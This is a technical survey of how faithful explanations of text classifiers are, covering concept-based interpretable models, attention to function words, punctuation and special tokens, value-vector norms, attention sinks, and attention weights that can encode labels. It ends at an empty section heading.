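Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give a definition that covers the gap between an exact sum and the effect of a removal. They call an explanation faithful, for a given kind of change to the model or its input, if it meets two conditions:

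- **Agreement:** the scores predict what happens when someone makes the change. If the scores imply a change of $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ in the output's score and the observed change is $\Delta\ell_y$, then $|\Delta\ell_y-\hat\Delta\ell_y|\le\xi$ for some chosen tolerance $\xi$.
- **Validity:** the model's training has prepared it for such changes. Deleting a word is a poor test if the model has never seen texts with missing words, because its output may then reflect the strangeness of the text.

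Suppose a word has a score of 0.6 and hiding it lowers the output by 0.55. With a tolerance of 0.1, the score passes the agreement test. If hiding the word lowers the output by only 0.1, the score fails, even if it was part of an exact sum.

Madsen and colleagues add three more requirements for a model to be inherently interpretable. The quantities that receive scores must be part of the calculation that produces the output, their human-readable descriptions must be accurate, and together they must account for a stated share of the prediction. SelfExplain's local scores fail the first requirement because the label doesn't depend on them. The definition applies only to particular questions about a model, and Madsen and colleagues say that meeting it doesn't make the whole network understandable.

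Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters, built to meet these requirements. It learns to write by filling in masked tokens, so it sees masks in every position during training. An input token's score is the change in the output when a mask replaces that token. This is leave-one-out on a model trained to handle masks. It avoids the problem of mixing because the token is removed before the first layer. Agreement holds automatically for one token, but not for several at once. In "not bad", the two separate scores may be a poor guide to what happens when both words are missing. People who train ordinary classifiers can also satisfy the validity condition by masking tokens during fine-tuning.

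### Concepts instead of words

Steerling-8B also explains its outputs by concepts, such as "state elections" or "sarcasm". Madsen and colleagues compiled a library of over 33,000 of them and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text. A concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer and splits each output score into

$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept explains. The model computes its output from this sum, so the decomposition is exact.

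Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computing power. Their main result is that the module made the models slightly worse, but the gap didn't grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the labelled concepts more accurately, and their predictions relied more on concepts and less on the unexplained remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

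This is encouraging for anyone who assumes that interpretability requires greater trade-offs in larger models. But Steerling-8B is a general language model, and the scaling study's interpretability measures concern concepts, so they are weaker evidence about word scores in text classification. A concept can also have a misleading name even when its contribution is exact. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains hidden information about gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of changing the concept, but a reader would misunderstand what had changed.

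*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) applies a similar idea to text classifiers without using labelled concepts. Small modules attached to several layers of a transformer turn its token vectors into a limited number of concept values. Learned gates filter these values, and the classifier receives only a summary of them from each layer. After training, a language model helps to name each concept from the short phrases and example texts associated with it.

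To test whether the classifier uses the concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues switched off the ones that most supported a prediction, which had a clearly larger effect than switching off the same number at random. They present this as evidence that the classifier relies on those values, not as proof that each one is a clean concept. On toxic comments, accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary ModernBERT classifier. On fine-grained emotions, the full model performed worse than RoBERTa, especially on rare labels, but using a frozen encoder already trained on the task recovered much of the loss.

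Concept scores largely avoid the objection about mixing because they don't attribute the evidence to a particular word. But the problem can return when someone names a concept after the phrases where it is most active. Gated Concept Adapters compute concept values from vectors that already include information from other words, so those phrases may not be the ones that activated the concept.

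## Which words receive the most attention

The invented heat map that gave "of" a weight of 0.60 illustrates a common complaint about attention, one version of which is that frequent adverbs and prepositions get more weight than the words that decide the label. Feng and colleagues' criticism of frequent words such as "between" is similar. No published count seems to support the complaint as stated for transformer classifiers. Punctuation receives far more than its share of attention in some recurrent classifiers, and special tokens outweigh ordinary words in BERT. But function words as a group seem to receive less than their share in BERT's last layer, and the little evidence about adverbs comes from a much simpler model.

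### Four kinds of token

Criticism of where attention falls tends to group together tokens that have little in common. Special tokens such as [CLS] and [SEP] are added to the original text, and punctuation marks appear in the text but aren't words. Function words, such as prepositions, articles and conjunctions, mainly serve a grammatical role. Adverbs usually count as content words, and they can decide a sentiment label. For example, "hardly funny" is a criticism and "very funny" is praise, so a large weight on "hardly" would count in favour of an attention heat map.

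Researchers also differ on which words count as function words. Jang, Byun and Shin (2024), in *A Study on How Attention Scores in the BERT Model are Aware*, count personal pronouns and most adverbs as content words, but "where" and "how" as function words. *Integral Transformer* (2025), which proposes a less noisy form of attention, counts pronouns as function words and groups special tokens with punctuation.

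A count also has to allow for how common each class is. The simplest correction is a ratio:

$$R_c=\frac{\text{share of attention on class }c}{\text{share of tokens in class }c}$$

If prepositions make up 12% of the tokens and receive 12% of the attention, the ratio of the two shares is 1 and the model isn't biased toward prepositions, even though they may receive more attention in total than adjectives do.

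Vanni, Longrée and Mayaffre (2026), in *Decoding Self-Attention*, show how strongly word frequency can affect attention totals that are not corrected for it. They trained small GPT-type language models on French presidential speeches, Cicero and Shakespeare, then added up the attention weights between each pair of words over the whole corpus. For the 300 most frequent words, these totals correlated at 0.80 to 0.97 with how often the two words occurred near each other. The researchers conclude that attention scores mainly capture co-occurrence. But a pair that occurs a thousand times adds a thousand weights to its total, so a model with equal weights everywhere would probably show a high correlation too.

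### Punctuation in recurrent classifiers

The strongest evidence that attention favours uninformative tokens comes from Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*. They trained LSTMs with a single attention layer for text classification, sentence-pair tasks and question answering, mostly on Jain and Wallace's datasets.

They blame the small effect of shuffling the weights on the similarity of the LSTM's vectors, which they measured with "conicity", the average cosine between each of a text's $m$ vectors and the mean of them all:

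$$\text{conicity}(H)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos\Big(h_i,\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}h_j\Big)$$

Conicity is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. For the ordinary LSTMs it was between 0.43 and 0.77, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. Suppose the vectors at "of", "dull" and "film" are (1.0, 0.1), (1.0, 0.3) and (1.0, 0.2). Any attention-weighted average of them has a first entry of 1.0 and a second between 0.1 and 0.3, so shuffling the weights can't change the average much.

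Mohankumar and colleagues then added up the attention on each part of speech, and found that punctuation received a surprisingly large share in several datasets. To reduce it, they trained a "Diversity LSTM", which has conicity as a penalty in its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-p(y\mid x)+\lambda\,\text{conicity}(H)$$

The table gives the three datasets for which they report exact figures.

| Dataset | Punctuation's share of tokens | Share of attention, ordinary LSTM | Share of attention, Diversity LSTM | Accuracy, ordinary LSTM | Accuracy, Diversity LSTM |
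|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 11.0% | 28.6% | 3.1% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Amazon reviews | 10.5% | 34.0% | 13.8% | 93.7% | 92.9% |
| Quora question pairs (QQP) | 11.6% | 23.0% | 3.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |

In the ordinary LSTM, punctuation therefore received between 2.0 and 3.2 times its share. The Diversity LSTM reduced this to about 0.3 times on Yelp and QQP, but on Amazon punctuation still received slightly more than its share. Across the four sentiment datasets, attention to adjectives rose by 49% on average. Accuracy mostly stayed close to the ordinary LSTM's, but it fell from 63.1% to 58.2% on questions about CNN news stories.

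The weights also became more important to the predictions. Shuffling them changed the output considerably more, and the label changed after fewer removals in Serrano and Smith's removal test. The weights' average correlation with gradients rose by 65%, though it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI's sentence pairs.

In another test, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate network to select a small set of words that was enough for the classifier to predict accurately. On Yelp, these words made up 17% of the text and received 44% of the ordinary LSTM's attention, about 2.5 times their share. The ratio for punctuation was nearly the same, so the ordinary LSTM favoured both informative words and punctuation. The Diversity LSTM gave the selected words more attention on all eight classification datasets. On Amazon, however, the selection also grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so the ratio fell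 from 2.1 to 1.7.

Fifteen computer science graduates compared heat maps from the two models, with three judging each of 200 texts per dataset. By majority vote, they thought the Diversity LSTM's map explained the prediction better for 72.3% of Yelp reviews, 62.2% of SNLI pairs, 88.4% of QQP pairs and 99.0% of simple reading-comprehension questions. These preferences measure plausibility. People would probably prefer a map with less shading on commas regardless of which words the classifier had used, so the shuffling and removal tests are better evidence that the explanations became more faithful.

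All these results come from recurrent networks, and Mohankumar and colleagues leave more complex models to future work. They suspect that a vector at a punctuation mark may hold a summary of the text. If so, using that vector may have helped the classifier.

### Function words in BERT

BERT's attention to the special tokens [CLS] and [SEP] makes its attention to other words hard to measure. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) added up the weights that each head gives to nouns, verbs, pronouns, negation words and other groups, before and after training BERT for particular tasks (fine-tuning). After fine-tuning, some heads gave more weight to nouns and direct objects, or to negation, but these weights were negligible compared with those on [CLS] and [SEP].

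Jang and colleagues excluded the special tokens. They averaged the heads in each layer of BERT-base and found which other word received the most weight from each word in a text. They counted how often that other word was a content word or a function word, and corrected for how common each class was. The table gives the last-layer ratios for six tasks. A ratio of 1 means that words of a class received the most weight as often as the class's frequency would predict.

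| Task | Content words, before fine-tuning | Content words, after | Function words, before fine-tuning | Function words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 1.27 | 1.12 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Is it a paraphrase? (MRPC) | 1.32 | 1.26 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Sentence sentiment (SST-2) | 1.13 | 1.15 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 1.11 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 1.37 | 1.17 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
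| Does a word have the same sense twice? (WiC) | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Function words have a ratio below 1 in every row, whereas the complaint implies a ratio above 1. In the sentiment task, the ratios imply that function words made up about 30% of the words but received the most attention only about 20% of the time. Fine-tuning raised their ratio in the three tasks that Jang and colleagues consider more dependent on syntax, and lowered it in the three that depend more on word meaning.

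Attention to content words was highest in layers 1, 10, 11 and 12, while attention to function words was highest in layers 2, 4, 8 and 9. A heat map of layer 8 might therefore fit the complaint about function words better than one of layer 12, although function words could still receive less than their share of attention in that layer.

This is the nearest thing to a direct test of the complaint, but it counts only the top word for each position and ignores the size of the weight. It doesn't separate prepositions from articles and conjunctions, and judging by the ratios, it seems to leave out punctuation along with the special tokens. More seriously, leaving out [CLS] also removes the weights that [CLS] gives, which are the only last-layer weights that affect the label. The table therefore describes weights that the classifier never used, and the CLS-A heat maps could look different.

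Averaging the heads also hides large differences between them. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), one head gave nouns 43% of its attention, while the average over all heads was 21%. For 13 of 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave more than double the average share. A researcher could probably support either the claim that attention favours prepositions or the claim that it doesn't by choosing a suitable head.

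*Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) trained language models on text with natural or altered function words. In the models trained on natural function words, a few attention heads, mainly in layers 3 and 4, accounted for most of the attention to function words in a test of grammar. These models were not classifiers, but the result is another reason not to judge a whole transformer by its last layer.

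### Sentiment words

Several studies of sentiment classifiers found that attention favours informative words. Razova, Vychegzhanin and Kotelnikov (2021), in *Does BERT look at sentiment lexicon?*, fine-tuned RuBERT, a Russian version of BERT, on news quotations, tweets about banks and social media posts. They compiled a list of 2,313 sentiment words that appeared in at least four of nine dictionaries. They compared the attention weights on these words with those on all other words for each of the 12 heads in the last layer.

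They report that about three quarters of the heads favoured sentiment words. That figure comes from 81 of 108 comparisons, because they tested each of the 36 heads on three collections of text, one with positive words, one with negative words and one with both. On the collection with both, 28 of the 36 heads favoured sentiment words.

This is encouraging for people who use heat maps, but the method has weaknesses. Razova and colleagues write in one passage that they compared average weights, and in another that they compared average distances between distributions of weights. A larger distance would show that the model treats sentiment words differently, but not that they receive more attention. The researchers also averaged the weights from all positions, so most of the weights they counted could not affect the label, as in Jang and colleagues' study. Because "all other words" includes nouns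 and verbs as well as prepositions, the result shows little about function words in particular.

Even a sensible heat map can mislead. In one of their examples, annotators labelled a post positive, and a word meaning "cool" received an average weight of 0.42, the largest in the text, but RuBERT classified the post as neutral.

Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, looked at all the layers of a transformer. They trained a six-layer model from scratch to sort film-review sentences into five sentiment classes, and a similar one to follow the emotion in spoken life stories. Their method, Layer-wise Attention Tracing, starts with one unit of attention at the top of the model and divides it among the positions below, layer by layer:

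$$A_h^{l}(i)=\sum_j \alpha_{ji}^{l,h}\,A_h^{l+1}(j)$$

Here $A_h^l(i)$ is the attention that position $i$ receives in head $h$ of layer $l$. A word's score is the sum of this attention over the heads in the first layer.

Wu and colleagues compared each word's average score with ratings from a dictionary in which people had judged how pleasant or unpleasant nearly 14,000 words are. The relationship was U-shaped in both tasks, with very positive and very negative words receiving more attention than neutral ones. Gradient scores showed no clear relationship of this kind. All eight heads also gave strongly emotional words more attention than equal weights would. The researchers also report that stopwords did not receive high scores, but they base this on word clouds and give no figures by word class.

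The tracing method is cruder than attention rollout because it ignores the residual connections. It also follows each numbered head separately down through the layers, even though head 4 in one layer has no special connection to head 4 in the next. The U-shape is still evidence that the weights carry information about sentiment, but it doesn't show that any particular word received the attention the method assigns to it.

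### When informative words gain weight

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, worked out mathematically why label-linked words tend to gain attention during training, and when this fails. In their main model, the attention layer reads word vectors directly. A word with vector $e$ has an attention score $a_e=e\cdot V/\lambda$, which the softmax turns into a weight, and a polarity score $s_e=e\cdot W$, which pushes the prediction towards "positive" or "negative". $V$ and $W$ are learned vectors, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor like the $\sqrt{d_k}$ in a transformer. With $m$ training texts, the attention score changes during training at the rate

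$$\frac{da_e}{d\tau}=\frac{1}{m\lambda^2}\Big[\lambda\,(V\cdot W)\,\pi(e)+\lVert V\rVert^2\rho(e)+F(e)\Big]$$

$\pi(e)$ is above zero for words that occur in positive texts, below zero for words in negative texts, and close to zero for words that occur equally in both. $\rho(e)$ is above zero for words linked to either label, and $F(e)$ tends to be as well, so these two terms raise the attention scores of both "charming" and "dull". All three terms add little to the score of a neutral word.

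The first term causes the problem because it raises the attention scores of one kind of label-linked word and lowers those of the other. A larger $\lambda$ makes this term more important relative to the others. In experiments on sentence sentiment with $\lambda$ at 10, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral ones. With $\lambda$ at 100, positive words scored lower than neutral ones. A classifier can still be accurate when its attention scores rank the words this badly. Accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 81.2%, because such a large $\lambda$ makes the attention weights almost equal, so the polarity scores determine the label.

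These experiments are weaker evidence about prepositions than they seem. Sun and Lu counted a word as neutral only if its counts in positive and negative texts differed by less than five. A word as common as "of" would rarely meet that condition, even if it had no connection to the label, so the comparison probably excludes the most frequent function words. The formula does suggest that rare words are at a disadvantage, since $\pi(e)$ and $\rho(e)$ are sums over a word's occurrences in the training texts. This fits Feng and colleagues' example of "drowsy", an informative but rare word that received too little weight.

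### Attention and human reading

The best corrected figures for adverbs come from Zhao, Zhang and Zhang (2022), who compared attention weights with eye movements in *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* They used two sets of sentences, ZuCo and ETSA-II, for which other researchers had recorded readers' eye movements. They trained a sentiment classifier with an attention layer directly on top of the word vectors. For each sentence, they took the three words with the largest weights and divided each word class's share of those three by its share of the sentence. They repeated this with random weights and with the number of times readers' eyes stopped on each word.

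| Word class | ZuCo: attention | ZuCo: random | ZuCo: human readers | ETSA-II: attention | ETSA-II: random | ETSA-II: human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 1.61 | 0.98 | 1.43 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.33 |
| Verbs | 1.41 | 1.01 | 1.27 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.29 |
| Adjectives | 1.67 | 1.13 | 2.04 | 2.87 | 1.10 | 1.78 |
| Adverbs | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.53 | 1.97 | 1.16 | 1.32 |

Adverbs received no more attention than chance would predict on ZuCo, but almost twice their share on ETSA-II. Of these counts, the ETSA-II figure comes closest to supporting the complaint about adverbs, but it is weak evidence of a mistake, because adjectives had an even higher ratio, human readers also favoured adverbs, and adverbs often carry sentiment. Since all four content classes have ratios above 1, the remaining tokens, including prepositions, must together have received less than their share.

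Zhao and colleagues conclude that attention resembles human reading. About half of the four most heavily weighted words on ZuCo, and 40% on ETSA-II, were also among the four that people looked at most. But readers tend to skip short grammatical words whatever their reason for reading. In "the film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", for example, "the" and "a" together received 5% of readers' eye fixations, while "mesmerizing" received 32%. Some of the agreement may reflect this habit rather than people and models using the same words to determine sentiment.

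The classifier had no encoder, so each weight applied to a single word's vector. Zhao and colleagues chose this design because adding an LSTM changed the weights significantly. They left out BERT because it splits words into fragments, although Jang and colleagues, and Razova and colleagues, found ways to combine the fragments' weights.

### Punctuation and pronouns as evidence

Mohankumar and colleagues treat punctuation as unimportant, which is reasonable for many tasks but not all. Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Explanations*, fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, to tell news articles from opinion pieces. They examined its explanations for 1,000 articles using discourse analysis, the study of how texts work in context. The highlighted tokens included signs of reported speech and references to time in news, and expressive punctuation, evaluative adjectives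 and first-person pronouns in opinion pieces. An exclamation mark or an "I" is a plausible reason to classify an article as opinion, so which tokens count as unimportant depends on the task.

Escouflaire and colleagues made their "attention maps" with layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method, so their results can't be added to the counts of raw attention weights. Asking experts to interpret highlighted tokens is also risky, because a skilled linguist could probably find a stylistic reason for almost any of them. Removing the exclamation marks and measuring the change in the prediction would show whether the classifier relied on them.

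### The missing count

Settling the matter would require measuring attention by word class in fine-tuned transformer classifiers, correcting for the frequency of each class, and reporting the results for every layer. Much of the method already exists. *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* (2019) compared each head's attention to parts of speech with how common they were in the text. *Studying Attention Models in Sentiment Attitude Extraction Task* (2020) treated prepositions as a separate group, for models that included a bidirectional LSTM. There is still no study that does both for BERT-type classifiers, with separate figures for special tokens, punctuation, prepositions and adverbs.

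A study of which words receive the most attention should report the weights from [CLS] separately from those of other positions. It should also compare each word class's share of attention with the share it would get if all tokens in the same text had equal weight. The weights in each text add up to 1, so a short review counts as much as a long one in the attention total but much less in the token total. *Integral Transformer* reports attention by layer and word class, but it passes the shares through another softmax, which makes them look more alike. For example, shares of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 would become about 0.38, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.21.

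The count would need several tasks and several training runs. Jang and colleagues found that the task changes the ratios, and the summarisation study found that two trained models had heads with different specialisations. Another reason to give separate figures for each layer is that a ratio of 2 for prepositions would mean something different in layer 1, where their vectors still carry little information about the topic, than in layer 12. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify the specialty of a research abstract from the average vector of either its content words or its function words. In the later layers of ModernBERT and a long-text version of RoBERTa, the function words' vectors were almost as useful as those of the content words.

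## Why uninformative words receive attention, and whether that is an error

Even if function words as a group receive less than their share of attention, "of", a comma or [SEP] can still have the highest weight in a single heat map. This has several possible explanations, though people tend to take it as a sign that something has gone wrong. The classifier may be relying on a useless word, in which case it needs better training. The weight may have almost no effect on the prediction, in which case the classifier is fine and only the map is misleading. Or "of" may be useful for the classification, in which case its weight is justified. Researchers have found some evidence for each explanation.

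### Short value vectors

A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, so a token's contribution depends on its vector as well as its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output at position $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

They measure the contribution of token $j$ by the length of the whole term, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$, where $f(x_j)$ is the token's value vector after multiplication by the output matrix.

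In the earlier review, the weights were 0.60 for "of", 0.30 for "dull" and 0.10 for "film". Suppose the transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1, 2.0 and 0.2. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding length gives contributions of 0.06, 0.60 and 0.02, so "dull" contributes ten times as much as "of" even though it has half the weight.

Real lengths usually differ much less than these invented ones. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base without fine-tuning and found that the lengths in a head typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times their average. With a length of 0.78 for "of" and 1.22 for "dull", the contributions would be 0.47 and 0.37, so "of" would still contribute the most.

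The correction matters most for special tokens. The weight on [SEP] and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the weight tends to be large where the vector is short, and the two largely cancel out. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS] and −0.25 for periods and commas. For all other tokens it was only −0.06, so a large weight on an ordinary word does not indicate that its vector is short.

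Kobayashi and colleagues also ranked words by their frequency in BERT's training data, with the most common word at rank 1. The table shows how the ranks correlate with the weights and the lengths, averaged over all heads.

| | All tokens | Without special tokens, periods and commas |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency rank and attention weight | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Frequency rank and vector length | 0.75 | 0.69 |

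Rare words have high rank numbers, so a positive correlation means larger values for rare words. Common words therefore have much shorter vectors and, leaving out special tokens and punctuation, slightly smaller weights, so BERT does not overweight them. A heat map of the weights leaves out vector length, which reduces the influence of common words more than the weights do. It can therefore exaggerate the importance of "of" even when the head gave it no extra weight.

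These averages cover all 144 heads and every position, and frequency is only a rough substitute for word class, so a fine-tuned classifier could still overweight prepositions in its last layer. But the figures suggest that Feng and colleagues' complaint about frequent words isn't true of BERT in general.

### The residual connection and normalisation

The output of the heads is only part of what a layer passes on. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the method to the residual connection and to layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector. They split the new vector at position $i$ into a part from other positions and a part from the position itself, and calculated

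$$r_i=\frac{\lVert\tilde x_{i\leftarrow\text{context}}\rVert}{\lVert\tilde x_{i\leftarrow\text{context}}\rVert+\lVert\tilde x_{i\leftarrow i}\rVert}$$

The table gives the average of this ratio as a percentage, for measures that include more and more of the layer.

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2 | 84.4 |
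| Weights mixed equally with the identity, as in rollout | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Weights, lengths and residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Weights, lengths, residual connection and normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

By the full measure, less than a fifth of the new vector comes from other positions, whereas the attention weights alone would suggest that nearly all of it does. A heat map of the weights therefore shows only how the heads divided that smaller part. This also adds to the evidence that attention rollout gives the residual connection too little weight.

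Even if other positions contribute only a small share in each layer, their contributions can add up. If each of twelve layers kept 81% of a position's own vector, only about 8% would remain at the end, calculated roughly and ignoring the feed-forward networks. The share from other positions also varied widely in BERT-base, from 1.3% to 61.3%. It was relatively high for masked tokens in the middle and later layers, probably because BERT has to fill them in from the context. [CLS], the position that matters for a classifier, may be another exception because it has no meaning of its own to preserve.

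### Weight that has to go somewhere

Short vectors explain how [SEP] can receive a lot of weight and contribute little, but not why a head puts weight there. The usual explanation is that the softmax forces a head to distribute all its weight, even when the text contains nothing it can use.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *What Does BERT Look At?* after studying BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. This token occurs twice in each passage of up to 128 tokens, so equal weights would give it about 1/64 of the attention. Heads in the early layers favoured [CLS], and those in the last layers favoured periods and commas.

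Clark and colleagues suggest that [SEP] serves as a "no-op", a place to put attention when a head's function doesn't apply. In one layer 8 head, the direct object of a verb gives its largest weight to the verb 87% of the time, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. They also considered whether [SEP] might collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use. If so, the [SEP] positions should spread their own attention widely, but more than 90% of it went to the [SEP] tokens themselves.

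They also calculated how sensitive BERT's word predictions are to each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, the gradients for [SEP] were very small, so small changes in attention to it would hardly change the output. This fits the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found. However, both studies used BERT before fine-tuning, and the gradients were calculated for its predictions of masked words rather than of a label.

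CLS-A uses only the attention weights from the [CLS] position. In the last layer of the pretrained model, [CLS] spread its attention about as widely as if it weighted 49 tokens equally. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* reports that after fine-tuning, [CLS] attended most to [SEP] on most tasks and to punctuation on the other three. An unedited CLS-A map would therefore often rank one of these tokens highest.

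Researchers often remove special tokens such as [SEP] from attention maps and show only the words. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) warns against drawing conclusions from the remaining weights if attention to special tokens affects the prediction. Removing these tokens also hides how little attention the words received. If [SEP] has a weight of 0.90 and ten words share the other 0.10, rescaling the words' weights to sum to 1 makes it look as if the words had received all the attention.

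### Attention sinks in newer models

Tokens that attract much attention but carry little information are now known as attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of them. Researchers have not agreed on how much attention makes a token a sink. One threshold cited in the review is 1,000 times the average, which no token can reach in a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens, because the attention weights from each position sum to 1.

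In models like LLaMA, the main sink is usually the first token, which every later position can attend to. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a measurement by Barbero and colleagues in which almost 80% of the attention in Llama-3 405B went to the start token. The Taiwanese hospital's classifier used a much smaller LLaMA-3 model. If that model has a similar sink, the classifier's ranking of phrases depends on how the model divided the small amount of remaining attention among many words.

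Function words can be sinks too. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that attention concentrates on tokens whose vectors contain a few enormous numbers, about 10,000 times the median in LLaMA2-7B. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token had these numbers, but in LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B and several other models, delimiters and words such as "and", "from" and "of" had them too. This is probably the most direct evidence that some transformers single out prepositions and conjunctions. But these were general language models, not classifiers, and in one of them, Mixtral-8x7B, the affected words mostly came early in a long text.

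The study then changed these numbers in LLaMA2-7B. Setting four of them to zero lowered average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their averages over many texts left it at 68.94%. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these numbers, but they act as constants that are nearly the same for every text. A large weight on such an "of" would not be an error by the model, but it would give a reader no information about the text.

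Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, showed that attention sinks don't depend on the enormous activations. Changing the normalisation suppressed the activations but left the sinks in place, and the researchers could suppress either one without making the language model worse. They also argue that sinks make some heads concentrate on nearby words, so attention to a sink may do more than occupy a head that has nothing useful to attend to.

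Some newer designs reduce attention sinks. Su and colleagues mention Qwen3-Next, which can turn down a head's output, and GPT-OSS, which has a learned term that absorbs unneeded attention. Heat maps from such models may highlight fewer uninformative tokens, but that alone wouldn't make the remaining weights faithful.

### Frequency in the pretraining data

A token's position can't explain every sink. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that language tags always received a lot of attention in the translation model NLLB-200, while punctuation received attention in proportion to its frequency in the training data. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, studied language models that, like BERT, use context from both directions. The tokens that received the most attention were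 mostly common structural ones, such as punctuation, though deeper layers gave more attention to content.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) offer a possible mechanism for BERT's attention to uninformative words. Two of the 768 numbers in each BERT-base vector have unusually large parameters in the normalisation step. Disabling both lowered a fine-tuned sentiment classifier's accuracy from 92.8% to 76.0%, while disabling two others chosen at random made no difference.

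These two numbers tend to be larger for tokens that were common in the pretraining data, and in many layers, tokens with larger values receive more attention. Puccetti and colleagues plotted the attention maps of layer 10 for one example text, with and without the two outliers. The ordinary maps had vertical bars, which mark tokens that almost every position attends to, and these bars disappeared when the outliers were disabled.

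To test whether frequency was the cause, they pretrained three smaller BERT models on differently prepared text and measured accuracy on sentence pairs. In the model trained with a [SEP] after every sentence, removing the most damaging outlier lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. In a model trained on text where rare tokens replaced many common ones, the worst drop was only from 76.8% to 74.4%. But when [SEP] was made about ten times rarer, the drop was larger, from 79.2% to 47.4%, so the frequency of [SEP] can't be the only cause.

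Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the replaced tokens made the model worse overall, which may partly explain the smaller drop. The retraining results also cover only accuracy, so the link between frequency and attention remains a correlation. For one of the two outliers, that correlation was negative in the first and last layers.

If the explanation is right, a large weight on a comma may be left over from pretraining and unrelated to the classifier's task. This seems more likely for maps of the middle layers than for CLS-A. The explanation also fits punctuation and special tokens better than prepositions, because common words receive slightly less weight than rare ones once those tokens are excluded.

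### Weights that give away the label

A classifier can also use attention to uninformative tokens to encode information about the label. Because the weights depend on the text, they can carry this information to later layers. In an extreme example from *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020), attention selects the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. Later layers could then determine the label from the position of the selected word, whatever the word is.

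They tested this on film reviews by adding the same four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every review. The model computed its attention from the whole review but could place it only on these four tokens and the first five tokens of the review. Either a simple sum or a recurrent convolutional network followed the attention layer. The table shows the percentage of attention on the added tokens, averaged over ten runs on the training data.

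| Network after attention | Reviews | On "A" | On "B", "C" and "D" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Positive | 68.0 | 0.3 | 68.3 |
| Sum | Negative | 0.1 | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| Recurrent convolutional | Positive | 16.1 | 0.9 | 17.0 |
| Recurrent convolutional | Negative | 1.3 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

The letters contain no information about the film, but the label can be predicted from their attention weights. Bai and colleagues suggest that the same letters received the most attention in different runs because the fixed word vector for "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the other three are closer to "bad".

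The experiment shows that such codes are possible, but not how common they are. The model had little else to use, because the first five words seldom show whether a review is positive. It also wasn't a transformer. In BERT, the residual connection already carries information about the label to the last [CLS] vector, which probably makes a code less useful.

A code would be hard to detect with the usual tests. Removing "A" might well change the prediction, so leave-one-out and attention could both mark "A" as important. Both results would be correct about the classifier, but neither would show a reader what was positive about the review.

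As one remedy, Bai and colleagues first train the rest of the network with random attention weights, then freeze it and train only the attention layer. The later layers can't learn a code because the attention weights they were trained on were unrelated to the label. The researchers report that this training produced better explanations when they used it with L2X, a method that selects words to explain another model.

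### When a function word deserves its weight

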